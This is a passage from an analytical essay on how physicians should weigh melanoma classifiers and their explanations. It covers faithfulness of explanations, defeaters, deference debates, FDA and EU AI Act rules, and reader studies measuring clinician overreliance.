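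In their paper *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, the philosophers Joshua Hatherley, Lauritz Aastrup Munch and Jens Christian Bjerring accept that post-hoc explanations only approximate what the model did, but argue that physicians can still benefit from them. They think critics ask too much of these explanations, because human experts' explanations often don't match how the experts reached their judgements either, and we rely on those.

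The best evidence for highlighting regions is a 2024 study by Senoner and colleagues, in which radiologists used software to look for lung lesions on chest X-rays. They were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when they saw highlighted regions with the software's predictions than when they saw the predictions alone. They followed correct predictions more often and overruled wrong ones more often. An explanation should have these effects, but they may not have occurred because the highlights were faithful to the software's reasons. A highlight shows the radiologist where to look again, and she may find a lesion she had missed, whatever made the software highlight that region. Her belief then rests on what she saw. So the study supports using highlights to direct attention even if they are unfaithful, but it doesn't establish how much the software's score should add to her own reading.

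The three philosophers also say that a good justification needn't be the actual reason for a decision. In their example, a manager rejects a proposal and cites the budget, while his real worry is his own position. The lack of money is still a good reason. They concede in a footnote that an insincere justification is a poor guide to action, because the manager would say no even if the money became available. This concession matters more to the physician than the example does, because if the stated reason is asymmetry but the classifier responded to ink, it will also flag the next inked mole, even if that mole is symmetric. She can defend this biopsy by pointing to the asymmetry, but she has learned nothing about when to believe the classifier.

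The comparison with human experts is partly fair, since a dermatologist who cites "asymmetry" may also have been swayed by the ink. But a developer can test a classifier for this in an afternoon by showing it the same lesion a thousand times with the ink added and removed. Nobody can run that test on a dermatologist, which is partly why we accept untested explanations from people.

Defenders also argue that explanations can help people predict how a model's output will change when the input changes, as Wang and Yin found in 2021. I find this their most convincing argument, but it requires faithfulness, because an explanation can support correct predictions only if it is right about what the output depends on. Critics go too far when they argue, as Rudin does, that a completely faithful explanation would have to equal the model. The sentence "Without the asymmetry, the score would have been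 10% instead of 17%" leaves out nearly everything about the network and can still be true. Before showing physicians that sentence, a developer should edit images of many lesions to make them symmetric and record how often the score falls by about the amount displayed.

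## Deciding when the physician should set the model's answer aside

A classifier can be wrong about a lesion even when its explanation is faithful. The physician therefore needs to know when to set the classifier's answer aside, and what to believe when she does.

### Evidence against melanoma and evidence against the model

A **defeater** is information that removes or weakens the justification for a belief. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) distinguishes two kinds. A **rebutting defeater** is evidence that the belief is false. Suppose the classifier reports "melanoma", and the patient brings ten-year-old photographs in which the mole looks the same as it does today. The photographs are evidence against melanoma, but they give no reason to doubt the classifier in general. An **undercutting defeater** is evidence that the grounds for the belief are unreliable. Surgical ink beside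 the mole gives the physician less reason to believe the classifier, but it isn't evidence that the mole is harmless.

Both kinds have a place in Bayes' rule. If the model's result and the physician's other evidence don't overlap, then

odds of melanoma = pretest odds × ratio of the model's result × ratio of the other evidence

The old photographs show that the mole has not changed, which makes the last factor smaller than 1. According to Caraviello and colleagues' figures, 16% of melanomas and 90% of other lesions have not evolved, so an unchanged mole has a likelihood ratio of about 0.18. Ink on the skin affects a different factor. It moves the likelihood ratio of the model's result toward 1, as it did for the certified network that gave more false alarms on marked skin.

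If the physician discards the result entirely, its likelihood ratio is 1, and she returns to the estimate she would have had without it. If the classifier answered "melanoma" on bad grounds, she shouldn't treat that as evidence for "nevus". Failing to return to her earlier estimate is more dangerous when the result is "benign". If she would have put the chance of melanoma at 10% without the classifier, and then notices that the photograph is blurred, she should go back to 10%.

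The physician can see blur and ink in the photograph. A result can also be unreliable because the training images included very few lesions of the same type, such as melanomas with almost no pigment, or few examples of skin as dark as the patient's.

If the patient's history shows that another doctor once removed half of the mole, this explains the asymmetry and undercuts any result that depended on it. The history can also bear directly on the diagnosis, since ten years without change counts against melanoma and a previous melanoma counts in favour of it.

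A physician can sometimes correct for a known fault instead of discarding the result. Lack and colleagues mention a washing machine that consistently underestimates when its cycle will end. An owner who knows it is always ten minutes short can add ten minutes. Likewise, a clinic that knows its classifier overstates the chance of cancer by a factor of two can halve the number. Ink on the skin is harder to correct for, because the physician rarely knows how much it changed a particular score. It is easier to clean the skin and take another photograph.

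### What the physician should know about the model beforehand

Theunissen and Browning (2022), in *Putting explainable AI in context*, propose that the institutions behind a medical system give doctors an **institutional explanation**, an account of why, when and for which patients they should rely on the system. It covers the designers' decisions as well as the system's technical specifications. One of their examples is a melanoma classifier trained mainly on images of light-skinned people. The result on the screen doesn't show this, but a physician who knows it can expect the classifier to be less reliable on dark skin, even without an explanation of the individual result. Theunissen and Browning point out that a doctor would defend her own reliability in much the same way, by describing her training and the kinds of skin she is most comfortable assessing.

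For the asymmetric lesion, the most useful facts would be these:

| Fact about the model | What it helps the physician notice |
|---|---|
| Training population | The patient's skin tone or age was rare in the training images |
| Intended use | The developers tested it on lesions that dermatologists already suspected, and this one is from a routine check |
| Inputs | The model never received the patient's history |
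| Known failures | Ink, hair or poor light can change the score |
| Performance by subgroup | The overall accuracy doesn't apply to this kind of lesion or patient |
| Date of the last audit | The clinic has changed its camera since then |

A model's intended use includes the question it answers. Theunissen and Browning discuss a neural network that predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients with asthma than for others. Doctors thought this was plainly wrong and ignored the system. The prediction was accurate, because hospitals treated asthma patients sooner and more intensively. The doctors needed to know that the network predicted what happens under the usual care for each kind of patient. A list of reasons with "asthma" at the top would not have told them this. A melanoma classifier can mislead in a similar way if its percentages describe lesions that surgeons chose to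 remove and the physician applies them to every mole she sees.

A system's failures often become known only when people use it in ordinary conditions. Google's software for detecting diabetic eye disease was about 90% accurate on sharp, well-lit, centred images. In clinics, where many images were blurry or off centre, it often couldn't read them and became a burden to the nurses.

A classifier's sensitivity can differ greatly between subgroups. Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022), in *Disparities in dermatology AI performance on a diverse, curated clinical image set*, tested two of the classifiers that DeGrave and colleagues audited. DeepDerm recognised 69% of the malignant lesions on light skin but only 23% of those on dark skin, and ModelDerm recognised 41% and 12%. Both are older classifiers, so these figures don't apply to current products, but they show that overall sensitivity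 can be a poor guide for a particular patient.

How much a low score should reassure a physician also depends on the type of cancer. The 2026 Barcelona study of DEXI implies that, with a cutoff of 3.5, the software caught 81% of all skin cancers, but only 64% of melanomas compared with about 91% of the others. A physician who knew only the 81% figure would be too reassured by a low score for a lesion that might be a melanoma.

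Theunissen and Browning want developers to tell doctors to be more sceptical of the classifier in subgroups with too few cases to measure its performance. For a patient in such a subgroup, the physician has no track record to rely on, however good the record is for other patients, though the missing figure doesn't show that the classifier fails there.

The facts that justify relying on a model also go out of date. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many hospitals adopted an algorithm from the software company Epic to predict which patients would deteriorate, although nobody had tested it independently. Theunissen and Browning think this was arguably no riskier than the alternatives at the time. But they think using it without independent testing was no longer acceptable eight months later, when doctors knew far more and both the virus and the patients had changed. They therefore want institutional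 explanations to include a plan for regular audits.

They also suggest that facts of this kind may be enough to justify using a system without explaining individual results. That is plausible when deciding whether to buy a classifier or use it on a certain group of patients. It is less plausible when the physician disagrees with one result, because she can't learn from the training population whether the ink raised this score. Theunissen and Browning also observe that a surgical consent form reassures patients only because they already trust medicine. They argue that accuracy scores and explanations of individual results likewise help doctors only if the doctors have good reason to trust the institution behind the system. The same seems true of a company's account of its own classifier, so figures from an independent audit should count for more than the company's own.

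### Replacing the physician's judgement or adding to it

Even when the photograph is good and the classifier has a strong record on patients like this one, the physician has to decide how much weight to give its answer against her own. According to the view Lange calls **AI preemptionism**, she should give her own answer none. When a system is a recognised authority on a question, its output should replace her reasons instead of being added to them. The argument is that if the system is right more often than she is, she will be right most often by following it, and mixing in her weaker evidence will only make her less accurate.

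Lange rejects this in favour of a **total evidence view**, on which the output is one reason among others. He worries that a doctor who lets the output replace her reasons will assume the software already accounts for everything she knows. She would give up her own medical reasoning and get none in return, because an opaque system supplies only an answer. After years of this, she might lose the skill to notice the system's mistakes.

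On Lange's account, the physician defers by default but withholds or reconsiders her deference in four situations:

- The question is outside the domain in which researchers validated the system.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
- She has independent evidence that the system plausibly didn't consider.

This is closer to preemptionism than it sounds, since the physician defers when none of the four applies. But with a pigmented lesion, one of them usually applies, because she has talked to the patient and a classifier that receives only a photograph lacks what she learned.

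The dispute depends largely on how much the physician's evidence overlaps with the classifier's. If the classifier has received everything she knows and weighed it correctly, her evidence adds nothing and both views lead to the same credence. If she alone knows that the mole hasn't changed in ten years, replacing her judgement with the classifier's discards a factor of 0.18. The track-record argument relies on average accuracy, but a source can be more accurate on average and still lack the fact that matters most in this case.

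Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, make a similar objection with an imaginary system that compares a patient who has a blood clot in the lung with thousands of others and recommends a full dose of blood thinners. The doctor prefers close monitoring because the patient is stable and she has heard about his earlier bad experience with such drugs. They also discuss a case from Grote and Berens in which a dermatologist and an algorithm disagree about a skin lesion with similar confidence. Grote and Berens find it reasonable for the dermatologist to defer because the algorithm probably learned from several experts. Pozzi and colleagues reply that claims about the accuracy of medical AI are often inflated, and that even real accuracy doesn't make a system an expert.

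A better argument for preemptionism is that people combine evidence badly. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment were no more accurate on average when they saw a network's predictions, although the network was more accurate than most of them. Physicians like these might make fewer mistakes if they simply followed the network, even though a perfect reasoner would do better still by adding her own evidence. But this doesn't show that the physician's evidence is worthless, because she could enter whether the mole has changed into a program that does the multiplication for her.

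### Expert, instrument or both

Preemptionism comes from debates about how laypeople should treat human experts, so some philosophers ask whether software can be an expert at all. Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024) argue in *Experts or Authorities?* that it can't, because expertise requires a connection to understanding and intellectual abilities that AI systems lack, however accurate their predictions. But they argue that when a person successfully makes a system part of her own thinking, the two together can form a hybrid that is both an expert and an authority. Any duty to defer would then be owed to the physician and her classifier together, so she would have no duty to defer to the classifier alone.

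Boisseau (2026), in *Expertise, opacity, and trust in AI systems*, argues against the idea that laypeople may trust AI systems blindly because they already trust human experts whose reasoning is just as hidden from them. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, reply that the comparison with human experts was meant to show that AI can be a source of authority and trust, not that it is an expert. They add that AI is a new kind of case, in which something can be both a scientific instrument and an expert.

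Whether the physician calls the classifier an expert or an instrument matters less than what she then expects of it. A dermatologist facing a case beyond her competence may hesitate or refer the patient to a colleague. Lange notes that AI systems don't show these signs of trouble, so a physician who thinks of the classifier as an expert may expect a warning it won't give. If she thinks of it only as an instrument, she may forget that its output is a conclusion based on some of the same evidence she used. Lack and colleagues allow that a technology can be a legitimate authority for a particular task if its users understand well enough what it can and can't do. That understanding has to come from the facts in the institutional explanation.

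### Whether to ask a second physician

In *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions*, Kempt and Nagel (2021) propose that a physician whose diagnosis conflicts with the machine's should consult another physician. Two doctors can exchange reasons and share responsibility, which a doctor and a program can't do. Kempt and Nagel also see a risk that physicians will look at the machine's diagnosis first and then construct their own to fit it. Researchers have since studied this in experiments on which judgement comes first.

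The simplest alternative is to act on whichever diagnosis is worse. Zoellick, Drexler and Drexler, in *Artificial intelligence in melanoma diagnosis*, expect a dermatologist to do this at first, cutting out the lesion to be safe if either she suspects melanoma or the software reports it. Later, if the software proves even slightly more accurate than she is, they expect its answer to prevail even when it is "harmless" and she suspects melanoma. She would then be responsible for decisions she no longer really makes.

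This rough calculation of each rule's effects assumes 1,000 lesions, 50 of them melanomas, and uses the sensitivities and specificities from the meta-analysis of prospective studies, which were close to 80% and 75% for both dermatologists and classifiers. If the dermatologist and the classifier make mistakes independently, they disagree on about 37% of the lesions, and Kempt and Nagel's rule would send all of those to a second physician. Removing every lesion that either of them suspects would catch about 48 melanomas, compared with 39 for the dermatologist alone, but it would also raise the number of needless excisions from about 236 to 410. That is roughly 20 more needless excisions for each additional melanoma caught, so the benefit and harm would about balance for someone who thinks a missed melanoma is 19 times as bad as a needless excision. In practice the two probably make some of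 the same mistakes, so they would disagree less often and removing every suspected lesion would catch fewer extra melanomas.

Pozzi and colleagues object that a second opinion may come too late for a blood clot in the lung, and that the second doctor may suggest yet another treatment. Both problems are less serious for a mole, because a few days' wait rarely matters and the choice is mostly between removing the lesion, monitoring it and leaving it alone. But a biopsy already brings in a pathologist, who has better evidence than any colleague looking at the skin. A second dermatologist is therefore most useful when a biopsy would be unusually burdensome, for example on the face or in a patient who has already had twenty. She should examine the lesion before she hears the first physician's answer or the model's, so that her opinion is independent of both.

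Asking for a second opinion only after a disagreement also treats agreement as safe. In *Agree to disagree*, Jongsma and Sand reply to Kempt and Nagel that the burden of proof is the same whether the physician and the system agree or disagree. This seems right for melanoma, since the physician and the classifier can miss the same early lesion. Even when they agree, she should still ask whether the mole has changed.

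### When the physician thinks nevus and the model reports melanoma

Suppose the classifier reports "melanoma, 46%" for the asymmetric lesion. Its developers have already corrected the figure for a clinic where 5% of lesions are melanomas, so the score multiplies the odds by 16. The physician thinks the lesion is a nevus. She has counted its asymmetry and size, with a ratio of 2 each, and the old photographs, with a ratio of 0.18. The classifier received only the new photograph. Her odds are

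1/19 × 2 × 2 × 0.18 ≈ 0.04

That is about a 4% chance of melanoma, just below the 5% at which she would biopsy the lesion rather than send the patient home.

If the physician replaced her own answer with the classifier's, she would put the chance of cancer at 46%. If she treated its score as entirely new evidence and multiplied her odds by 16, she would put it at about 37%. Both figures are too high if the classifier used the same asymmetry and size that she did. The right figure depends on what else contributed to the score. The table assumes that the stated reasons are faithful and gives each feature's ratio in brackets.

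| Model's reasons | What the physician finds | Her credence | What she should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetry (2), size (2), blue-grey patch (4) | The patch is there, and she had missed it | 13% | Monitor the lesion or biopsy it |
| Asymmetry (2), size (2), blue-grey patch (4) | The patch is ink | 4% | Clean the skin and take another photograph |
| Asymmetry (8), size (2) | Nothing new, and published data support a ratio of 2 for asymmetry | 4% | Keep her own estimate |
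| Asymmetry (2), size (2), everything else (4) | She can't check the rest | Between 4% and 13% | Take another photograph or ask a colleague |

If the patch is real, neither the physician nor the classifier was right, because she missed a sign of melanoma and it lacked the photographs that count against melanoma. At a 13% chance of melanoma, she shouldn't send the patient home. Whether she monitors the lesion or removes it depends on how harmful she thinks a few months' delay would be.

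The hardest case for the physician is the part of the model's answer that the explanation doesn't account for. If she thinks it is equally likely to reflect real evidence or an irrelevant cue, she should put the probability of cancer at about 8%, halfway between 4% and 13%. That is above her threshold for sending the patient home, so she can't dismiss the result just because nobody can explain it. She is in the same position if nobody has tested the explanation for faithfulness, since any reason it lists could differ from what the model actually used.

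Disagreement calls for more caution when the physician suspects melanoma but the model's score is low. Suppose she puts the chance of melanoma at 17% and DEXI gives a score below 3.5. In Barcelona, such a score divided the odds of melanoma by only about two and a half, so the chance is still about 8%, and higher if the software failed to detect something she can see. She would need much stronger evidence from the model that the lesion is benign before sending this patient home.

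These cases suggest a short procedure:

1. Before reading the result, check that the photograph is usable and that researchers have tested the classifier on lesions and patients like this one. If the photograph is bad, take another. If there is no relevant record, leave the result out.
2. Estimate the chance of melanoma from the examination and the patient's history.
3. Compare the model's reasons with the lesion. Count a real sign that you had missed, and leave out signs that are absent or that you have already counted.
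4. Compare the new estimate with the thresholds for monitoring and biopsy.
5. If something you can't check could still change the decision, get another photograph or a second opinion, or do the biopsy.

The physician checks for faults before reading the result because she would otherwise tend to find them in results she dislikes. Few physicians will multiply ratios during a consultation, so the software should do the arithmetic and show her which evidence it has counted.

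### What the law requires a physician to be told

Some software that advises doctors is exempt from regulation as a medical device by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). To qualify, it must meet four criteria. The best known is that the software must be intended to let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them (Covington, *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance*, 2026). According to the law firm Katten, this means explaining the software's intended use, inputs, methods, validation and limitations in plain language. National Law Review reports that the FDA also considers how urgent the decision is and how far the software automates it.

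A melanoma classifier doesn't qualify for the exemption, however good its explanations are. According to a summary by the law firm Frier Levitt, another criterion excludes software intended to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, and the training provider CITI Program counts dermatology images as medical images. The FDA therefore regulates such a classifier as a device. The independent-review test helps determine which software is exempt from device regulation, but it doesn't give physicians a general right to a classifier's reasons. The current guidance, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), is dated January 29, 2026.

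The European Union's AI Act comes closer to requiring an institutional explanation. A melanoma classifier will generally count as high-risk under the Act because it is a medical device that needs outside assessment. Article 13 requires the developer to make it transparent enough for deployers, such as hospitals, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The developer must also supply instructions that cover the intended purpose, the accuracy, known circumstances that create risks and, where appropriate, performance for particular groups of people. The Act doesn't require a reason for every score. A physician will see the instructions only if her hospital passes them on.

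Article 14 requires that the people who oversee a system be able to disregard or override its output. Pozzi and colleagues complain that rules of this kind don't specify when overriding is appropriate. The Article 14 duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

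The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, doesn't require every algorithmic decision to be interpretable, though papers on explainable medical AI often claim it does. Article 22 concerns decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. For those decisions, Article 15 entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". That right belongs to the patient rather than the physician, and it can be met without an interpretable model. A physician who examines the lesion and makes up her own mind isn't making a solely automated decision. If she always followed the classifier, that would be less clear, because the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a 2023 case about credit scores that a score can itself count as the decision when others rely on it heavily.

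## Testing what physicians come to believe

A developer can show that an explanation is faithful without having physicians read it, but she has to run an experiment to find out what they believe after reading it. This is usually a **reader study**, in which clinicians diagnose a fixed set of cases with and without assistance. Many reader studies report how often the clinicians were right and how much they trusted the software. Both figures can go up even if the clinicians get no better at noticing when the software is wrong.

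### What to measure

Suppose a physician thinks a lesion is a nevus. The classifier then reports "melanoma", giving asymmetry and size as its reasons, and she changes her answer. If the lesion is a melanoma, the software has corrected her. If it is a nevus, the software has misled her. An explanation that merely makes her readier to follow the classifier will produce more changes of both kinds, and her accuracy depends on the mix:

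accuracy = r × accuracy when the output is right + (1 − r) × accuracy when it is wrong

Here r is the share of outputs that are right. If r is 80%, an explanation that raises accuracy by 10 points when the output is right and lowers it by 30 points when the output is wrong still raises total accuracy by two points.

**Overreliance** is accepting the model's output when it is wrong, and an explanation can increase it even while overall accuracy improves. A test should therefore report physicians' accuracy separately for cases where the model is right and cases where it is wrong. Researchers also need each physician's answer from before she saw the output, because she might have made the same mistake without seeing it.

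Tests should ask for the physician's credence as well as her diagnosis. In the double-counting example, the right credence was 17%, but a physician who counted asymmetry and size twice arrived at 46%. With a biopsy threshold of 5%, she would remove the lesion in either case, so counting correct decisions would not reveal the error. The **Brier score**, which is the average squared difference between the credence and the outcome (1 for melanoma, 0 for anything else), does reveal it. Lower scores are better. If 17 of 100 such lesions are melanomas, a credence of 17% scores 0.14 and a credence of 46% scores 0.23.

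Reported trust can't replace any of these measurements. A physician who rates her trust in a classifier at 8 out of 10 might give the same rating to a much worse one. Higher ratings for right outputs than for wrong ones would be some evidence that her trust is justified, but to check this, researchers must record both her rating of each output and whether the output was right. Self-assessed understanding has a similar problem. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, a systematic review, describes a study of six kinds of output in which clinicians' actual understanding often differed from what they thought they understood.

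The same review found 33 studies that explicitly measured trust, of which 24 reported a positive effect. Only six measured safety. Two of those reported a positive effect, two a negative effect, one a mixed effect and one no effect. These counts don't show how large any effect was. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support* reviewed 20 studies of imaging software and found only two that showed clinicians an explanation. None tested whether the clinicians understood it or whether it changed their decisions.

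### Three rounds with the same lesions

Chanda and colleagues tested their named-feature system in 2022. At that time, the only large reader study of explanations in dermoscopy had found that participants mostly ignored the explanations. Chanda and colleagues' study, published in January 2024, had 116 clinicians, all but one of them dermatologists or dermatology residents. Each clinician assessed 15 images, including one repeat, and half of the 14 different lesions were melanomas.

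Of the 116 clinicians, 109 went through their images in three phases, at least two weeks apart. The other seven had taken part in a pilot study with different images and joined at the second phase. In the first phase the clinicians worked alone. In the second they saw the classifier's diagnosis, and in the third they also saw its reasons, with each feature outlined on the photograph. The researchers told them the classifier's sensitivity and specificity but not that the lesions were the same each time.

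Clinicians' balanced accuracy was 66.2% without AI, 72.3% with the classifier's diagnosis and 73.2% when the reasons were added. Only the first increase was statistically significant. With the reasons, 52 clinicians did better than with the diagnosis alone, 34 did worse and 30 did the same. The classifier's own balanced accuracy was 81%, so a clinician who always copied its answer would have been more accurate than the average clinician who read its reasons.

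The explanations made clinicians agree with the classifier slightly more often, raising agreement from 77.1% to 79.5%. When the classifier was wrong, agreement rose from 63% to 67.9%, but this increase was not statistically significant, and its 95% interval ran from a fall of 1.2 points to a rise of 10.9. The study was too small to show whether explanations make clinicians accept more wrong answers, because the classifier was right 81% of the time and each clinician saw only about three wrong answers.

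Combining these figures with the formula for accuracy gives a rough estimate of the explanations' effect. Clinicians' accuracy rose by about two points when the classifier was right, from roughly 81% to 83%, but fell by about five points when it was wrong, from 37% to 32%. If the drop is real, the explanations made clinicians more inclined to accept the classifier's answers without helping them spot its mistakes. Overall accuracy still improved slightly because the classifier was right about four times as often as it was wrong.

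The 63% overstates how much overreliance the software caused. People often misdiagnose the same lesions that a classifier does, and many clinicians would have given the same wrong diagnosis on their own. The researchers had unaided answers from 109 of the 116 clinicians but did not report how often those answers matched the classifier's mistakes.

Accuracy measured how clinicians labelled the lesions, which is also not quite the same as what they would have done about them. Clinicians could answer "melanoma", "nevus (leave in)" or "nevus (excise)", and the study counted both nevus answers as "nevus". A clinician who chose "nevus (excise)" for a melanoma was therefore scored as wrong, although the patient would have had the melanoma removed.

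### Trust, confidence and displayed certainty

Chanda and colleagues report that the explanations raised clinicians' confidence in their diagnoses by 12% and their trust in the classifier's decisions by 18%. But on the ten-point scales the clinicians used, average confidence rose only from about 7.5 to 7.8 and average trust from about 6.7 to 7.0, or 3% to 4% each. The larger figures are probably averages of the percentage change for each image, which give too much weight to increases. If one clinician's rating goes from 5 to 10 and another's from 10 to 5, the changes are +100% and −50%, which average to +25% even though the average rating is the same as before.

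Clinicians' trust ratings averaged 7.55 when they agreed with the classifier and 4.8 when they did not. The ratings therefore mostly measure agreement, so a physician who misses an early melanoma will give a high rating to a classifier that misses it too.

When clinicians and the classifier both chose melanoma, the clinicians also tended to trust it more if its reasons matched those they had given in the first phase. The correlation was weak (0.23), and for nevi it was slightly negative. Matching reasons can show a physician that the classifier uses sensible features, but she has already counted those reasons, so they should change her credence least.

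The system also showed how certain it was by labeling each feature it reported with either "strong evidence" or only "some evidence". Trust averaged 6.95 when the classifier was certain and 6.96 when it was not. Clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses was a little higher when the classifier was certain (7.82 against 7.69), but a gap about half that size already existed in the second phase, when nobody could see the label.

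Clinicians may have had a good reason to ignore this label, because it described a single feature and not the diagnosis. The system needed two melanoma features to call a lesion a melanoma, so strong evidence of one could accompany a doubtful diagnosis. Ignoring the label may therefore not mean that clinicians ignore uncertainty in general. A fairer test would display a calibrated probability of melanoma and check whether clinicians' credences follow it.

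### The order of the phases

Every clinician saw the explanations last, in the third phase. By then all of them had used the software once and most had assessed the same lesions twice, which alone could have made them more confident. They also knew they were using the explainable version, and a tutorial video had just taught them how to read it, so they may have given the ratings they thought the researchers hoped for.

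The order matters more for the small later changes than for the first comparison, where accuracy rose by six points. A control group that saw the plain diagnosis in both the second and third phases would have shown how much confidence and trust rise with repetition. Without that group, we can't tell how much of the increase in confidence and trust came from the explanations.

Experience also seemed to matter. Clinicians who were more involved in dermoscopy gained slightly more from the explanations, with a correlation of 0.2. Those who rarely used a dermatoscope were the most accurate group when shown only the diagnosis, and their accuracy fell the most when the reasons were added. A physician who doesn't know that a pseudopod is a finger-like projection at the lesion's edge can't check whether the lesion has one, and might do better to follow the diagnosis. However, the groups were small,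 and this pattern could be due to chance.

### The eye-tracking study

A second test of the approach gave a more favourable result. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 76 dermatologists each diagnosed 16 images, half of them melanomas, while a webcam or a dedicated device tracked their eyes. Their balanced accuracy was 79.9% when they saw only the classifier's diagnosis and 82.7% when they also saw its reasons. The gain of 2.8 percentage points was statistically significant and amounts to a little under half an image out of 16 per dermatologist.

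The researchers suggest three reasons for the difference from 2024. The dermatologists only had to give a diagnosis, without rating their trust or confidence. The classifier was better, with a balanced accuracy of 86.5% on its internal test images. It also showed only its highest-confidence explanation, which made the screen easier to read and the explanation more likely to be correct. All three reasons are plausible, and testing the last one separately would be useful to designers.

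But the two studies may not disagree. Judging from the reported P values, the 2024 result is compatible with anything from a loss of about one point to a gain of nearly three, and the 2025 result with a gain of between about half a point and five. A true gain of two points would fit both. The fact that only the 2025 result was significant doesn't show that explanations worked better in that study.

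The fixed order is a problem here too, because the dermatologists again saw the explanations second, about three weeks after the plain diagnoses. The eye-tracking study cites research showing that physicians remember few medical images. That makes it less likely that the dermatologists recalled particular lesions, but they could still have become more used to the task and the software. There was also no phase without AI, and the paper reports no figures for how often dermatologists accepted wrong diagnoses. The extra 2.8 points could therefore have come from better judgement or from following a fairly accurate classifier more closely.

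Dermatologists' eyes settled on more points when they disagreed with the classifier than when they agreed, about 20 versus 14 when it gave only a diagnosis and 23 versus 17 when it also gave reasons. This suggests that they looked less closely when they agreed, whether or not the diagnosis was correct, and so could miss mistakes they shared with the classifier. The explanations raised the counts in both situations, but they also put more on the screen to look at.

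### Four kinds of explanation for lay people

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) separated correct outputs from incorrect ones and compared several forms of explanation. According to Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, *Nature Medicine* published the work on August 4, 2026, as *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis on clinicians versus lay people*. The detailed results come from the 2025 preprint.

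In the first experiment, 623 people without medical training judged whether ordinary photographs showed a melanoma or a nevus. Each person saw 12 images, chosen so that the classifier was right about ten and wrong about two. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four displays. One showed only the classifier's prediction and confidence. The other three each added either a Grad-CAM heat map, similar images with the same label, or a written rationale.

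Participants were right 69.7% of the time on their own and 75.8% of the time with AI. This table shows by how many percentage points each display raised or lowered their accuracy.

| Display | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written rationale | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

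The displays rank in the same order in every column. The more a display helped when the classifier was right, the more it hurt when the classifier was wrong, and the loss was always about 1.6 or 1.7 times the gain. We would expect this if the explanations differed only in how strongly they persuaded people. The loss would exceed the gain because participants were right more often than not on their own, so they had more right answers to lose than wrong ones to correct. If an explanation had helped them judge the output, its loss would have been smaller relative to its gain.

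The written rationale has the best result in the last column. By the table's figures, it would stay ahead of the bare prediction until the classifier was wrong on 42% of the images, and at that error rate both displays would make people less accurate. Overall accuracy is therefore almost useless for detecting the harm done by wrong advice. That harm was 21.1 points with the rationale and 14.6 with the bare prediction, a difference that was only just statistically significant.

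GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023, wrote the rationales to explain a separate classifier's predictions. They rarely included signs that weren't there, and more often included features that were only partly present or hard to see. In one case, the classifier mistook an unusual-looking nevus for a melanoma, and GPT-4V wrote that "the shape of one half does not match the other half". The lesion may well have been somewhat asymmetric, but the suggestion that this made it a melanoma was false, and a person without training had no way to check it.

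Three dermatologists rated the explanations for correctness and informativeness. When the classifier was right, low-quality rationales raised participants' accuracy more than low-quality heat maps or similar images did, so people followed poor written explanations more readily than poor visual ones. Xu and colleagues think a fluent account feels complete, whereas readers have to interpret a heat map themselves. They acknowledge that their instructions to the model may have made it sound too confident. A newer model, or one told to list the evidence against its answer, could have a different effect.

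### The physicians' results

The second experiment involved 153 primary care physicians. The lead author, Orson Xu, says in MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that "the same explanation can help an expert and mislead a beginner". The physicians' results support this, but less strongly than they first appear to, because the physicians did a much harder task.

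The physicians saw photographs of skin conditions and typed in up to three diagnoses. Most cases were one of four diseases: atopic dermatitis, pityriasis rosea, Lyme disease and cutaneous T-cell lymphoma, a cancer that can look like a rash. The rest came from 30 other common conditions. Without AI, the physicians put the correct diagnosis first 11.5% of the time. With AI, that rose by 21.5 percentage points.

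The prediction alone helped physicians most, adding 25.8 points, and the written rationale helped least, adding 17.7. This order is the reverse of the lay participants', but the difference was not statistically significant, so it is too early to tell developers that physicians do better without reasons.

Wrong predictions hardly changed the physicians' accuracy in any group, and Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians resisted them. But the physicians' accuracy started at 11.5%, so it couldn't fall by more than 11.5 points, whereas the lay participants started at about 70%. Accuracy also stays the same when a physician switches from one wrong diagnosis to another. Suppose a physician looks at a lymphoma, thinks "psoriasis", reads the AI's "atopic dermatitis" and switches. She has accepted a false output, perhaps with more confidence than she had before, but her score is still zero. To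 measure resistance, the researchers would have to count how often physicians adopted the AI's wrong diagnosis.

The team gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students to separate the effects of experience and difficulty. The students relied on the AI more than the physicians did. This comparison is better, but one of its measures is flawed. The researchers called people "deferential" if they were never right when the AI was wrong. Each physician saw only two or three wrong predictions, and someone with 11.5% accuracy would get two such cases wrong 78% of the time without seeing the AI. The label therefore applies to people who lack skill as well as people who defer. This may partly explain why the deferential participants were less accurate before they saw any advice.

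Written rationales did have one advantage for the physicians. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.49 with rationales, compared with 0.08 without AI, so more confident physicians were more likely to be right. This doesn't mean they were well calibrated, since physicians who all overstate their chances of being right by 30 percentage points can still show a perfect correlation.

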